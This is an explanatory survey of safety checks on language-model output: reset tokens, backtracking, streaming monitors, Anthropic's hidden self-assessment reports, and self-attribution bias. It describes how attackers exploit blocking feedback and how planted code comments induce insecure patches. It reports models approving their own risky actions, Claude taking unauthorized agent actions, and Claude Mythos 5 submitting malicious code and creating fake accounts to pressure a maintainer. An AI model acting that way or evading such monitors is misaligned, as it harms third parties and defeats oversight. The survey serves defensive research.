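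The summary method has to train the model to write harmful summaries, which the service must then hide, whereas reset training leaves the unsafe draft out of the loss. A further version uses reinforcement learning to reward safe summaries as well as safe replies, and it lowers the attack success rate to 0.4%. But once a model plans only safe answers, the review has little left to catch. Most of the improvement may then come from better planning, which safe-completion training also aims for.

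Learning to answer safely does not necessarily teach a model to check answers for safety. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models before and after supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. All three became worse at judging whether a given answer was safe. The largest model's F1 score fell from 71.1% to 53.9%, below the 60.4% that random guessing would score.

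The researchers then trained the models only to judge answers they had written themselves, with no examples of safe replies. The largest model's F1 rose to 89.3%. Its attack success rate on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 44.4% to 6.8%, compared with 18.4% after training on safe answers. The F1 score makes the method look better than it is, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the training critiques and supplied the correct labels for the test. The attack results don't have this problem, since a different model judged them. Training a model to check its answers can thus improve them even when the service runs no separate check. It also seems to make checking a habit. Under attack, the trained model examined the safety of its own behaviour in 50.4% of its reasoning, up from 16.0%.

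### Once the answer has gone wrong

All this training happens before the model is deployed. If an unlucky token or an unfamiliar prompt then leads the model to start writing something harmful, no separate system checks the output and stops it. The model has to correct itself, and it may not do so unless it was trained to recover or reset.

In one *ShallowDefend* experiment, the researchers forced the decision to "refuse" and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply. With no harmful text supplied, even the untrained models always replied safely, but a handful of harmful tokens removed most of that protection. Protection lasted longer in the trained Llama model and only slightly longer in the trained Qwen model, and it weakened in both as the harmful text grew. *ShallowDefend* leaves such prefill attacks out of scope because it assumes that attackers control only the user's side of the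 conversation. However, a model can also begin a harmful passage on its own, as GPT-5.4 did on prompts whose limits it could recognize.

Defenders of better training can reply that it makes harmful answers rare, which weakens the case for a check. Suppose a check catches 90% of harmful answers and stops 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 10,000 answers are harmful, it stops 90 of them and 99 harmless ones. If training cuts the harmful answers to 10, the check stops 9 of them and about 100 harmless ones. A developer could reasonably decide that the check is no longer worth the interruptions if the harmful answers are only tactless remarks. But if they help people make weapons, preventing nine may well justify a hundred false alarms, especially since attackers can keep trying until they get a harmful answer.

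OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the share of safe completions as its main measure of how the model handles difficult requests, and runs those tests with the other safeguards switched off. It reports that Astra resists adversarial prompts much better than its predecessor, including prompts from automated attackers not used in its training. In the public service, OpenAI still adds run-time classifiers to make successful attacks harder.

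## Claude's assessment of its own finished responses

Most run-time checks change what the user receives. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also run one that leaves the answer unchanged and reports the conversation to the company. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) calls this self-assessment. After each of Claude's responses, the service adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation, and Claude writes a brief report.

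The report records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The user never sees the instruction or the report. Both are removed from the conversation, so they can't affect Claude's next reply.

A Chinese press report, 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), describes an example that Anthropic published. A user who claims to be running a security exercise asks for a program that encrypts files, and over several messages has Claude turn it into ransomware. Claude then files a hidden report in which it classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that it did not refuse, and assigns the highest priority, 10. In a second example, Claude refuses but still files a report, with a priority of 5.

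### Earlier models that labelled their own answers

The idea of having a model judge its finished answer is several years old. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), a language model, which can be another copy of the one that wrote the answer, judges whether the text is harmful. This judge reads the answer without the request, so it would have trouble with an answer in code, as Anthropic's first answer classifier did. It also has to read the whole text again.

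In *SELF-GUARD*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained the chat model Vicuna to end every answer with a tag judging it "harmful" or "harmless". A simple filter removes the tag and replaces any answer tagged as harmful with a fixed message. The model first learned to explain why texts from a toxicity dataset were or weren't harmful, then to add the tags. The researchers argue that tagging is easier than refusing, because the model can base its judgement on the answer as well as the question.

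For a question q and an answer a, the loss in the second stage is

L = −log p(a | q) − log p(tag | q, a)

The first term trains the model to write the answer, and some of the answers in the training data are harmful. Wang and colleagues want the model to answer every question in detail and rely on the tag for safety. If the tag is wrong, the user may get a harmful answer that the original model would have refused to give.

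On nine common kinds of adversarial prompt, the method cut Vicuna's attack success rate from 61.1% to 5.2%. On 666 prompts that people had used in practice, the rate fell only from 56.1% to 38.2%, and the results varied widely by topic. The rate fell from 54.7% to 3.5% for fraud and from 44.4% to 5.9% for malware, but rose from 62.4% to 86.5% for forbidden health advice and from 52.0% to 87.1% for financial advice. The toxicity data is probably the cause, because bad financial advice can be polite, and a model that has learned to look for toxic text will tag it as harmless.

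### Training Claude to write the report

Anthropic took its definition of harm from its own policies. According to another Chinese press report, AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作* (2026), the company gave these policies to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote model assessments for each rule. 新智元 adds that the training data paired violations with harmless requests that look similar. One pair contrasts a scan of a hospital's internal network with a student's question about how a vulnerability works. Some examples were in other languages or disguised.

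Claude then learned to imitate these assessments through SFT. The training data includes many conversations in which Claude complied with a harmful request, because those are the ones it most needs to report. To avoid teaching Claude to comply, Anthropic computed the loss only on the assessment. This drops the first term of the formula above and keeps the second, the same precaution used for unsafe drafts in reset training.

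In the reinforcement learning that followed, Claude wrote its own assessments and earned a reward based on six criteria. AI寒武纪 lists these as a valid format, a correct decision on whether there was a violation, the right category, the right subcategory, a correct record of whether Claude had refused, and a priority close to the stronger model's.

After this training, the instruction can be short because it no longer has to include the policies. The conversation is also still in the KV cache, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write its report, while a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation.

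The report averages about ten tokens, too few for a category, a score and a full sentence of explanation, so reports on harmless conversations are presumably much shorter than the ransomware one. Ten tokens after a 500-token response make the output 2% longer. According to AI寒武纪, the reports add under 2% to computation on real traffic, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers.

### What the reports catch

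Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with those of a stronger language model instructed to find harmful conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations the stronger model flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, which according to 新智元 are those scoring 7 or more.

These figures measure Claude's agreement with a stronger model. If that model misses a kind of harm, Claude's score doesn't drop for missing it too, and any harm that only Claude finds counts as a false positive. A test against human judgements could therefore give higher or lower figures.

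Recall rose steeply with model size. At the same false-positive rate, 新智元 gives 16% for the smallest of four models, 44% and 53% for the middle two, and 96% for the largest. The 96% probably comes from a different set of conversations than Fable 5's 78%, which was measured on a sample of real traffic. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also found that general ability helps. In its tests, commercial monitoring products did poorly, while a frontier model simply asked to monitor the requests did significantly better. It also reports that models often answer questions they have flagged as harmful.

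Anthropic also tested whether Claude could report harms left out of its self-assessment training. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on those subjects hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and just over 90%, according to AI寒武纪. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues tested on unfamiliar datasets did far worse, catching at most 43% of harmful requests. But Claude had surely learned about fraud and hacking elsewhere in its training. The experiment therefore shows that Claude applies the reporting habit to harms it already understands, which is a weaker result than showing that it can recognize a harm nobody has thought of.

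新智元 reports that, in real use, about a third of the flags concerned behaviour that Anthropic's existing rules did not cover, and that more than half of the flagged organisations had not triggered any other safeguard in the previous month. The team traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer and gave the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it found a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money.

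### Why a 1% error rate is tolerable here

A commenter quoted by 新智元 objects that even a 1% false-positive rate affects a great many innocent people. For example, if 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, then in a million conversations Claude would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the harmless ones, so about 93% of the flags would be false. If each flag ended a conversation, the check would interrupt honest users about 20 times as often as the production classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues, which refuse 0.05% of traffic.

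Anthropic instead collects the flags every night and groups them by organisation. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to a human team. Grouping helps because random errors are scattered across organisations, while deliberate misuse produces many flags in the same one. A company with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 10 false flags. If 100 of the 1,000 were part of a scam, it would get about 87 flags, far more than random errors would produce.

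This works less well for errors that aren't random. A company that tests clients' security might set off the same false alarm every day, and would look just like a customer that misuses Claude every day. An administrator can therefore add a note to the hidden instruction saying that the user has permission to study a particular piece of software, which can't be established from the conversation alone. AI寒武纪 reports that Claude then stopped flagging work on that software but still flagged attacks on other targets.

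Grouping is also less useful for detecting misuse by someone who has only a few conversations a day, since a single harmful one barely stands out. Self-assessment is best suited to finding large-scale misuse, which is what the published cases involve.

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), a suspected violation can lead to a warning, slower or limited access, suspension or account termination. Someone Claude has wrongly flagged can't object to a report they don't know about, so a fair outcome depends on the human reviewers. 新智元 reports that customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data are exempt from self-assessment. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of a separate service for these customers. According to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026), the service looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations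 stay in the customer's own cloud.

### Blocking at once or reviewing later

Anthropic also tried using self-assessment to block harmful conversations as they happened. In a test with 24 forbidden tasks, blocking reduced successful attacks only from 19 (79%) to 13 (54%). With so few tasks, the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. But when Claude filed its reports silently, it flagged 21 of the 24 runs. If the 24 runs were the same ones in which 19 attacks succeeded without blocking, Claude reported at least 16 of those attacks.

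The check recognized most of the attacks but stopped few of them. According to both press reports, this is because a blocked attacker learns which message caused the problem. The attacker can then reword that message and try again, and needs to get past the check only once. With silent reports, the attacker has no reason to change anything, and Anthropic needs only one flag to start looking at the account.

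The effect is large even if the attacker learns nothing and just keeps trying. Suppose a check flags 78% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets past the check | Chance that the check flags at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 53% | 99% |
| 5 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If one wording of a request fails, others tend to fail too, which helps the defender. But an attacker who learns from each block becomes more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated attackers continuously test the company's safeguards.

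This objection applies to some degree to every safeguard that withholds an answer, including a request-level refusal, because the attacker learns that the attempt failed. Halting a streamed answer reveals more, because the attacker also sees the last words the monitor let through. A reset reveals less than a halt if the service hides the discarded draft. The attacker then sees only a refusal or a safe answer after a slightly longer wait, and can't easily tell whether the model reset or declined from the start.

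How useful a block is to an attacker depends mostly on how often the check misses. If it misses 22% of independent attempts, an attacker needs between four and five tries on average. If it misses 1 in 10,000, the attacker needs about 10,000 tries, and a company that logs its blocks should notice the account long before then. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found no universal attack on Anthropic's production classifiers, even though they too could learn from failed attempts. Those classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects, which makes such a low miss rate easier to achieve than it would be across an entire usage policy.

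The 54% is therefore evidence against blocking with this check, and probably with any check that misses a fifth of harmful attempts. We can infer little from it about a much more accurate check. The figure also doesn't matter when nobody is attacking. If a model adds a sexist remark to an answer about something else, the user won't keep rewording the question to get the remark back. Backtracking would spare the user the remark, but a report that somebody reads the next morning would come too late.

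Later review always has that drawback. In the ransomware example, Anthropic has a record of the program, but the user already has a working copy. Losing an account the next morning hurts a group that needs Claude every day to run scams, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one conversation. If a company relied on later review alone, the first successful attack would get through. On Fable 5, Anthropic still uses separate classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work as it happens.

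### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

O’Shei (2026) raises the usual objection to self-checks in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, which is that a prompt that misled the writer may also mislead the judge. The objection has some force here because Claude's report comes from the same weights and cached conversation as its answer.

The 21 flagged runs show that this does not usually happen. The hidden instruction gives Claude a different task, which it has practised on conversations where it had already complied. Attackers now know the instruction exists, though, and could write text meant to influence the report. They would have to do so without seeing the result, and their only feedback would be the closure of an account, which doesn't tell them which conversation was responsible.

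According to the press reports, Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge that Claude is likely to share the blind spots of the stronger model whose judgements it learned from, and that it may be lenient towards its own work. Any leniency matters little when the user is misbehaving, but more when Claude is at fault. Still, Claude has reported taking actions as an agent that its user had not authorized, once it was instructed to report them.

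Those were presumably mistakes that Claude wasn't trying to conceal. A model that deliberately deceived its user could then describe the conversation as harmless, and the training doesn't obviously prevent this, since it rewards agreement with the stronger model on conversations that researchers chose. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check: the model's own for subtle misuse over several turns, and fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't bypass.

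## How the checks compare on robustness, overrefusal, delay and training

The table compares request-level refusal with the main systems that check the answer. Percentages under robustness are attack success rates unless the cell gives another measure. The figures for request-level refusal come from models with ordinary safety training and no check on the answer.

| System | Who judges | When | What follows | Robustness | Overrefusal | Delay | What training needs |
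|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request-level refusal | The model | Before the first token | Refusal | Llama 3 8B: 85.0% (prefill), 62.5–84.0% (optimized prompts) | Gemma 2 9B: 14.0% of XSTest | None | Example refusals or ranked pairs of answers |
| Reset token | The model | At every token | New answer from the start | Llama 3 8B: 2.6% (prefill), 16.5–37.0% (optimized prompts) | No rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous | About 1 second on safety prompts | 1,367 safety pairs, SFT and DPO |
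| Backtracking (RLBF) | The model | At every token | Removal of the last passage, then more text | 3–7% (harmful text supplied mid-answer), 1–2% (plain harmful queries) | No rate in the main results | Depends on the buffer | 300,000 examples, a critic, SFT and reinforcement learning |
| RAIN | The model, in words | Every few words | A different continuation | 19% (33B model), 72% (7B model) | No rate, but similar helpfulness | About 4 times the writing time | None |
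| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | A probe on the model's states | Every 25 tokens | Halt | 1.5–5.0% (AdvBench) | 0.4% of XSTest, plus the model's own refusals | About 4% | 600,000 labelled examples for the probe |
| Streaming content monitor | A separate model | At every token | Halt | Catches 97.2% of harmful answers | 2.3% of harmless answers | Little, as it runs alongside | 29,000 answers with labels for single words |
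| Qwen3Guard, streaming | A separate model | At every token | A risk level for the operator | Misses 7.9% of unsafe answers | 4.6% of safe XSTest answers | Little, as it runs alongside | Token labels made with other models |
| Anthropic's production classifiers | A probe, then a separate model | During writing | Halt | 1 serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real traffic | About 1% more computation | Synthetic exchanges based on a written constitution |
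| Safe-completions | Nobody at run time | – | A limited but useful answer | People judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe | No single rate | None | Written policies and two reward models |
| Self-assessment | The model, in words | After each response | A report to the company | Flags 78% of harmful conversations | None, as the answer stays (1% false flags) | None for the answer, under 2% more computation | Assessments by a stronger model, SFT and reinforcement learning |

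### Why few of these figures are comparable

A fair comparison changes only the check. The reset experiments come close, because Zhang and colleagues trained their baseline on the same data without the reset token, so the fall from 85.0% to 2.6% in the prefill test is good evidence for the method. But the baseline's safety training used only 1,367 pairs. Commercial models are trained on far more, so their request-level refusal is usually stronger than in the first row.

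Comparing one system with another is harder. Gibberish prompts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Llama with resets and 4.7% of the time against RLBF on AdvBench, but the two teams started from differently trained models and used different requests. Sel and colleagues also reran Zhang and colleagues' attack for suppressing the reset token, but aimed it at the backtracking tokens. RLBF's rates stayed at 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. That is encouraging, although the search may have failed to find anything better than the ordinary attack. RLBF's main results do not include the fluent prompts that worked best against the reset models.

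The figures for external monitors measure something different again. The streaming content monitor's 97.2% is a share of a fixed collection of answers, none of which were written to fool it. Anthropic's figure of one weakness in 198,000 attempts comes from people searching for an attack that worked on most of eight questions, and nearly all of their attempts were failed steps in that search. Neither figure can be converted into the other.

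False-positive rates are measured over different units, such as sessions or exchanges. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions that trigger the safeguards at under 5%. If a session contained 20 exchanges and alarms were independent, a rate of only 0.26% per exchange would produce a 5% rate per session.

A low attack success rate also means little without a false-positive rate, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations before they had people attack the exchange classifier and the older pair of classifiers to compare them.

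### Most alarms are false when misuse is rare

How many alarms are right depends on how common harmful conversations are. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r the share of those that the check catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)f )

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. At the 78% rate reported for self-assessment, the check would catch 78 of them.

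| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 78 | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| 0.05% | 78 | 500 | 13.5% |
| 0.01% | 78 | 100 | 43.8% |

Catching all 100 harmful conversations instead of 78 would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 0.8% to 1.0%, so an operator who wants more reliable alarms has to lower the false-positive rate. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of lower rates, because a stricter threshold usually also misses more harmful conversations.

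If the check halts the answer, a 1% false-positive rate means it interrupts 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At 0.1%, it still interrupts 13. An operator might accept 13 interruptions to stop instructions for a weapon, but probably not to stop a rude joke.

The same 1% is tolerable if an alarm only starts a closer look. Suppose a slower classifier reads the 10,077 flagged conversations, clears 99% of the harmless ones and confirms 95% of the harmful ones. That leaves about 100 false alarms and 74 correct ones, so 43% of the final alarms are correct. The slower classifier reads only 1% of the traffic. The result would be worse if the conversations that misled the first check also tended to mislead the second. People could do the second reading instead, but at three minutes per conversation this would take about 500 hours.

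Google's design for its Gemini models further limits which cases get a closer check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system in which a small probe scores every case, and a language model that needs more compute judges only those with scores between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which increases the total compute. The paper also treats false alarms on ordinary short conversations and false alarms on deliberately difficult harmless ones as separate errors to minimize, which helps because a probe can do well on one and badly on the other.

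A false alarm does even less harm if the check rewrites the flagged passage and lets the response continue. The 9,999 harmless conversations would go on, each with a passage replaced. If nine in ten replacements were as good as the original, about 1,000 users would get a slightly worse answer, and nobody would be left without an answer. A reset that ends in a refusal doesn't have this advantage, because it is as bad for the user as a halt.

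Rewriting also suits faults that are much more common than weapons requests. If 1 answer in 100 contained a sexist or otherwise offensive remark, 44% of the same check's alarms would be correct at a 1% false-positive rate. But users can't see what a rewrite has removed. They probably won't complain about a missing useful warning, as they will about an answer that stops halfway, so the operator has to look for such errors itself.

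### Harmless examples improve both rates

Reducing overrefusal often reduces robustness, but better training data can improve both. When Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's first classifiers, adding synthetic examples of permitted subjects to a fixed pool of harmless text improved robustness by over 40%. They set the thresholds by how often the classifiers flagged harmless queries, so a classifier that gave those queries lower scores could use a lower threshold and catch more attacks without refusing more often.

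In early experiments, the team also reduced false positives by finding which harmless subjects a classifier refused too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining the classifier. Operators can repeat this whenever users report a new kind of error, provided the errors are visible.

*ADTGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each token before the service releases it. In one example, a model answered a question about violence on the internet with 424 tokens, including phrases such as "violent rhetoric". The highest risk score was 0.0036, below the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor released the whole answer. The researchers chose this example from six prompts to show the monitor working well, so we can't infer from it how often the monitor succeeds.

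### Holding text back or taking it back

A service that checks text before showing it must first collect a block of tokens. If each block has B tokens, the model writes v tokens a second, and each check takes D seconds, the user waits B/v + D seconds for the first words. The table assumes 50 tokens a second and leaves out D.

| Arrangement | Wait before any text appears | Text the user sees before the check |
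|---|---|---|
| Hold back a whole 500-token answer | 10 seconds | None |
| Blocks of 100 tokens | 2 seconds | None |
| Blocks of 25 tokens | 0.5 seconds | None |
| Show at once, retract if necessary | None | Everything written before the alarm |

Checking the output in blocks adds little to the total time if the model writes the next block while the service checks the previous one. The text just arrives in bursts. But the service can't hold back a block it has already released if the next one changes its meaning.

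Yu and colleagues calculated how much their sentence-by-sentence monitor would slow an answer. For N tokens in M sentences, pausing the model at every check takes

N/v + M × D

seconds in total. If the model keeps writing during the checks, the total is

N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max( 0, D − N/(M × v) )

Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next sentence. Their average answer has 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, and each check takes 36 milliseconds, so the checks would fall behind only if the model wrote faster than about 278 tokens a second. At 500 tokens a second, the checks would add 276 milliseconds to an answer that takes 320 milliseconds to write.

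A monitor that judges every token has less time for each decision. Kavumba and colleagues divide the time a monitor takes per decision by the time the generating model takes per token. On their equipment, Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds per token and the 70B version took 99.2. A monitor that needed 20 milliseconds per decision would have a ratio of about 2 with the small model, so it would have judged only about 245 tokens by the time the model had written 500. With the large model, the ratio would be 0.2 and the monitor would be idle most of the time. Large, slow models are therefore easier to monitor at every token than small, fast ones.

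Rereading the text from the start can also make a monitor fall behind. If a whole-answer classifier checks a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens without a cache, it reads 16,896 tokens in total, about 16 times the length of the answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that the streaming version's processing time grew almost in proportion to the answer's length in tests, while the whole-answer version became much slower on long answers. Fast processing doesn't guarantee an early alarm, though. In a harder set of unsafe cases, the streaming version raised an alarm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. At 50 tokens a second, the other third would have run for more than two and a half seconds without one.

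Microsoft offers both ways of delivering text to companies that use OpenAI's models through its Azure service. By default, the service buffers the answer, checks it and releases it in chunks, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The filters look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists four severity levels for each, and content at the lowest level passes. Optional filters look for other problems, such as protected material.

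Customers can choose an asynchronous filter instead. The service then sends each token immediately, and the filters check the text afterward. Messages with no new text give the character position the filters have reached and the part of the answer their latest findings cover. If the filters find a violation, the service sends an error and ends the stream. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. In English that is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. In one sample, a user requests the lyrics of a Beatles song. The service sends the first words, then ends the stream after the filter for protected material has checked about another 1,000 characters.

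The service doesn't delete harmful text the user has already seen, so the customer's own application has to remove it when the error arrives. Microsoft recommends the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, and the buffered default for public chatbots in regulated industries. In either mode, customers pay for the tokens generated before the filter acts. Protected material that the asynchronous filter flags late may fall outside Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims against customers.

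Retraction may protect an ordinary reader better than the five-second delay suggests. At 50 tokens a second, about 37 words appear every second, but most people read only about four. If an offensive passage appears ten seconds into an answer and disappears five seconds later, someone reading from the top will probably not have reached it. But someone who wanted the passage can copy it or record the stream, and a program that acts on the text may already have acted. An assistant that reads its answers aloud can't retract a sentence it has spoken. Retraction is therefore a reasonable response to accidental offence but a poor one to dangerous instructions.

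Backtracking combines the two approaches because its buffer hides short deletions but longer ones are visible. Sel and colleagues calculate that RLBF saves an average of 72.6 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE, or 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on hosted models. That implies a speed of about 21 to 29 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, the saving would be about 1.5 seconds.

### What each method takes to train

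The methods need different kinds of access to the model. Rethinking, the version of Any-Depth Alignment in which the model starts a new turn, needs only a way to add text to the conversation. RAIN also needs the model's token probabilities. A probe needs the model's internal states, and reset tokens, backtracking, safe-completions and self-assessment need further training of the model. An external monitor needs none of this access, so a company can use one to check a model it rents.

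Among the methods that change the model, the reset token needs the least safety data. Zhang and colleagues discarded about 90% of the available pairs, keeping only those in which Llama Guard 2 classified the preferred answer as safe and the other as unsafe. RLBF needed 300,000 examples and about 800 hours on A100 graphics processors for each model, including 550 hours of reinforcement learning. The largest model had 9 billion parameters. BSAFE used 128,000 generated question-and-answer pairs and four A100s. Its new tokens are easy to add, because Sel and colleagues could use spare ones already in the Llama and Gemma vocabularies.

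RLBF also depends on a critic to judge the practice answers, but the critic doesn't have to be excellent. The main one judged about 98% of 100 hand-made test cases correctly. With a weaker critic that judged 82% correctly, harmful queries succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% with the main critic. Sel and colleagues report only attack success rates for this experiment, which would not show whether a critic that wrongly flags good passages had taught the model to delete them.

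Labelling data is the main work in training an external monitor. The Qwen team used several large models to find the token at which each answer became unsafe. *Kelp* (2025), another monitor for unfinished answers, needs only one label per answer, yet its F1 score was higher than that of Qwen3Guard's streaming version in most comparisons on public datasets. Anthropic's probe also learns from one label per exchange, so detailed labels may be less necessary than they first seemed. The token labels that a monitor produces at run time can also help with prevention. Li and colleagues used those from their streaming content monitor to improve a language model's safety training.

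The methods have different side effects. BSAFE's training data made ordinary answers worse, a problem that RLBF's new data largely fixed. *ShallowDefend*'s method increased overrefusal. Circuit breakers produce incoherent text when they trigger. Sel and colleagues found that circuit breakers also let 17% to 21% of harmful queries through, compared with 1% to 2% for RLBF.

External monitors don't affect the model's abilities, and developers can update them without retraining the model. A probe, however, may need retraining when the model changes, since even harmless fine-tuning weakened the Any-Depth Alignment probe.

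### Common ground and differences

All of these methods rely on people's policies or another model's labels to define harm, so a fault in the definition carries over to the check, however early or late it runs. Most of them also let operators adjust how cautious the check is after training, through a threshold, a mode or the logit of a special token. Safe-completions have no comparable setting because the limit is part of how the model writes, so changing it reliably requires more training.

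The checks differ most in what the user loses to a false alarm. Halting loses the rest of the answer, resetting loses the whole draft, backtracking loses a passage, and a silent report loses nothing unless somebody acts on it. As one would expect, researchers tolerate more false alarms from the gentler methods, but they have also measured those false alarms less. Anthropic measured how often its halting classifiers interrupt real traffic. For resets and RLBF, the main results include no false-positive rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, the ones most likely to trigger a needless correction. Until somebody measures that rate, the case that rewriting causes less overrefusal than halting rests mainly on the user losing less to each false alarm.

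## How a self-check could be verified

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. A developer's claim that a self-check catches 98% of harmful answers, for example, depends on how well the self-check was tested. Self-checks are harder to test than external monitors because the same model can judge the same text differently depending on where it appears in the conversation.

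### One patch, two verdicts

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate work as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate work that appeared in different places. In the baseline condition, the work was in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the work and rated it in a single response. In the previous-turn condition, the work appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

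In the main test, the models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program's code) for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so wrong patches were likely. The models then rated how correct each patch was. The software's own tests determined whether a patch worked, so the scoring didn't depend on another model's opinion.

The AUROC here is the chance that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The share of pairs rated in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to 11 in 100.

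The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so the two groups moved closer together and no threshold can separate them as well as before. If the models had added two points to every rating, an operator could have corrected for it by raising the threshold two points.

In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches in which the model obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

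The researchers found no consistent change in the bias when they varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias depends on where the work appears, so removing the author's name wouldn't help.

It also largely disappeared when the models rated other models' code, for which Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 even in the same-turn and previous-turn conditions. A developer who tested the check on a fixed collection of patches would therefore expect it to be almost perfect and might set its threshold accordingly.

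According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in this comparison, but according to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 could come from differences between the two judges. However, the researchers also had the models rate each other's patches in many pairings, and the bias was strongest when the writer and the judge were the same model.

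Fixed texts can even suggest the opposite bias. Seven of the ten models rated a set of essays about ethical questions as more harmful, on average, when the conversation presented the essays as their own, although they had not written them. The shift was largest for Gemma 3 27B, at 2.4 points. A developer who relied on those essays might conclude that Gemma rates its own work harshly.

### Does the bias affect a check in the middle of an answer?

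In the baseline condition, a model still judges its own work, so a self-check can avoid most of this bias by copying the text into a new conversation. But the check then can't reuse the KV cache, and that reuse is why Claude's self-assessment takes little compute. Khullar and colleagues warn developers about this tradeoff.

Most self-checks on partial outputs take place in the original conversation. A model that writes a reset token or a backtracking command judges its text within the same turn. Rethinking opens a new turn after the partial output, so it is closer to the previous-turn condition. Neither position is clearly safer. Same-turn ratings were slightly worse at separating working patches from failing ones, but previous-turn ratings led to more approvals of insecure patches.

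There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in ordinary answers. Khullar and colleagues only asked models for ratings, whereas reset training teaches a model to object to text in its own turn. Also, the mistake that led a model to write a faulty patch can make the patch look right when the model checks it, while a threat or a set of weapons instructions is usually easier to recognize. But the drafts in reset training come from a dataset, so a model could stay lenient towards its own. RLBF and self-assessment should help more because the model practices on its own output.

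In the Any-Depth Alignment experiments, asking the model about its own answer stopped nearly every attack on Gemma but let most of those on Qwen through. Gemma's result means that a model can judge its own text well within the same conversation. Qwen's failure might come from self-attribution bias or from poor judgement in general. The experiments didn't test Qwen on the same text in a new conversation, so we can't determine which.

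That experiment would take little compute. Researchers could stop an answer after 200 tokens, ask the model whether the text is harmful, then ask the same question about the same text in a new conversation. Repeating this at several lengths would show whether the bias grows as the model writes more.

### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

A check can also fail when the model's judgement is sound. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) published its investigation in October and reported that no real-world harm resulted.

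Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

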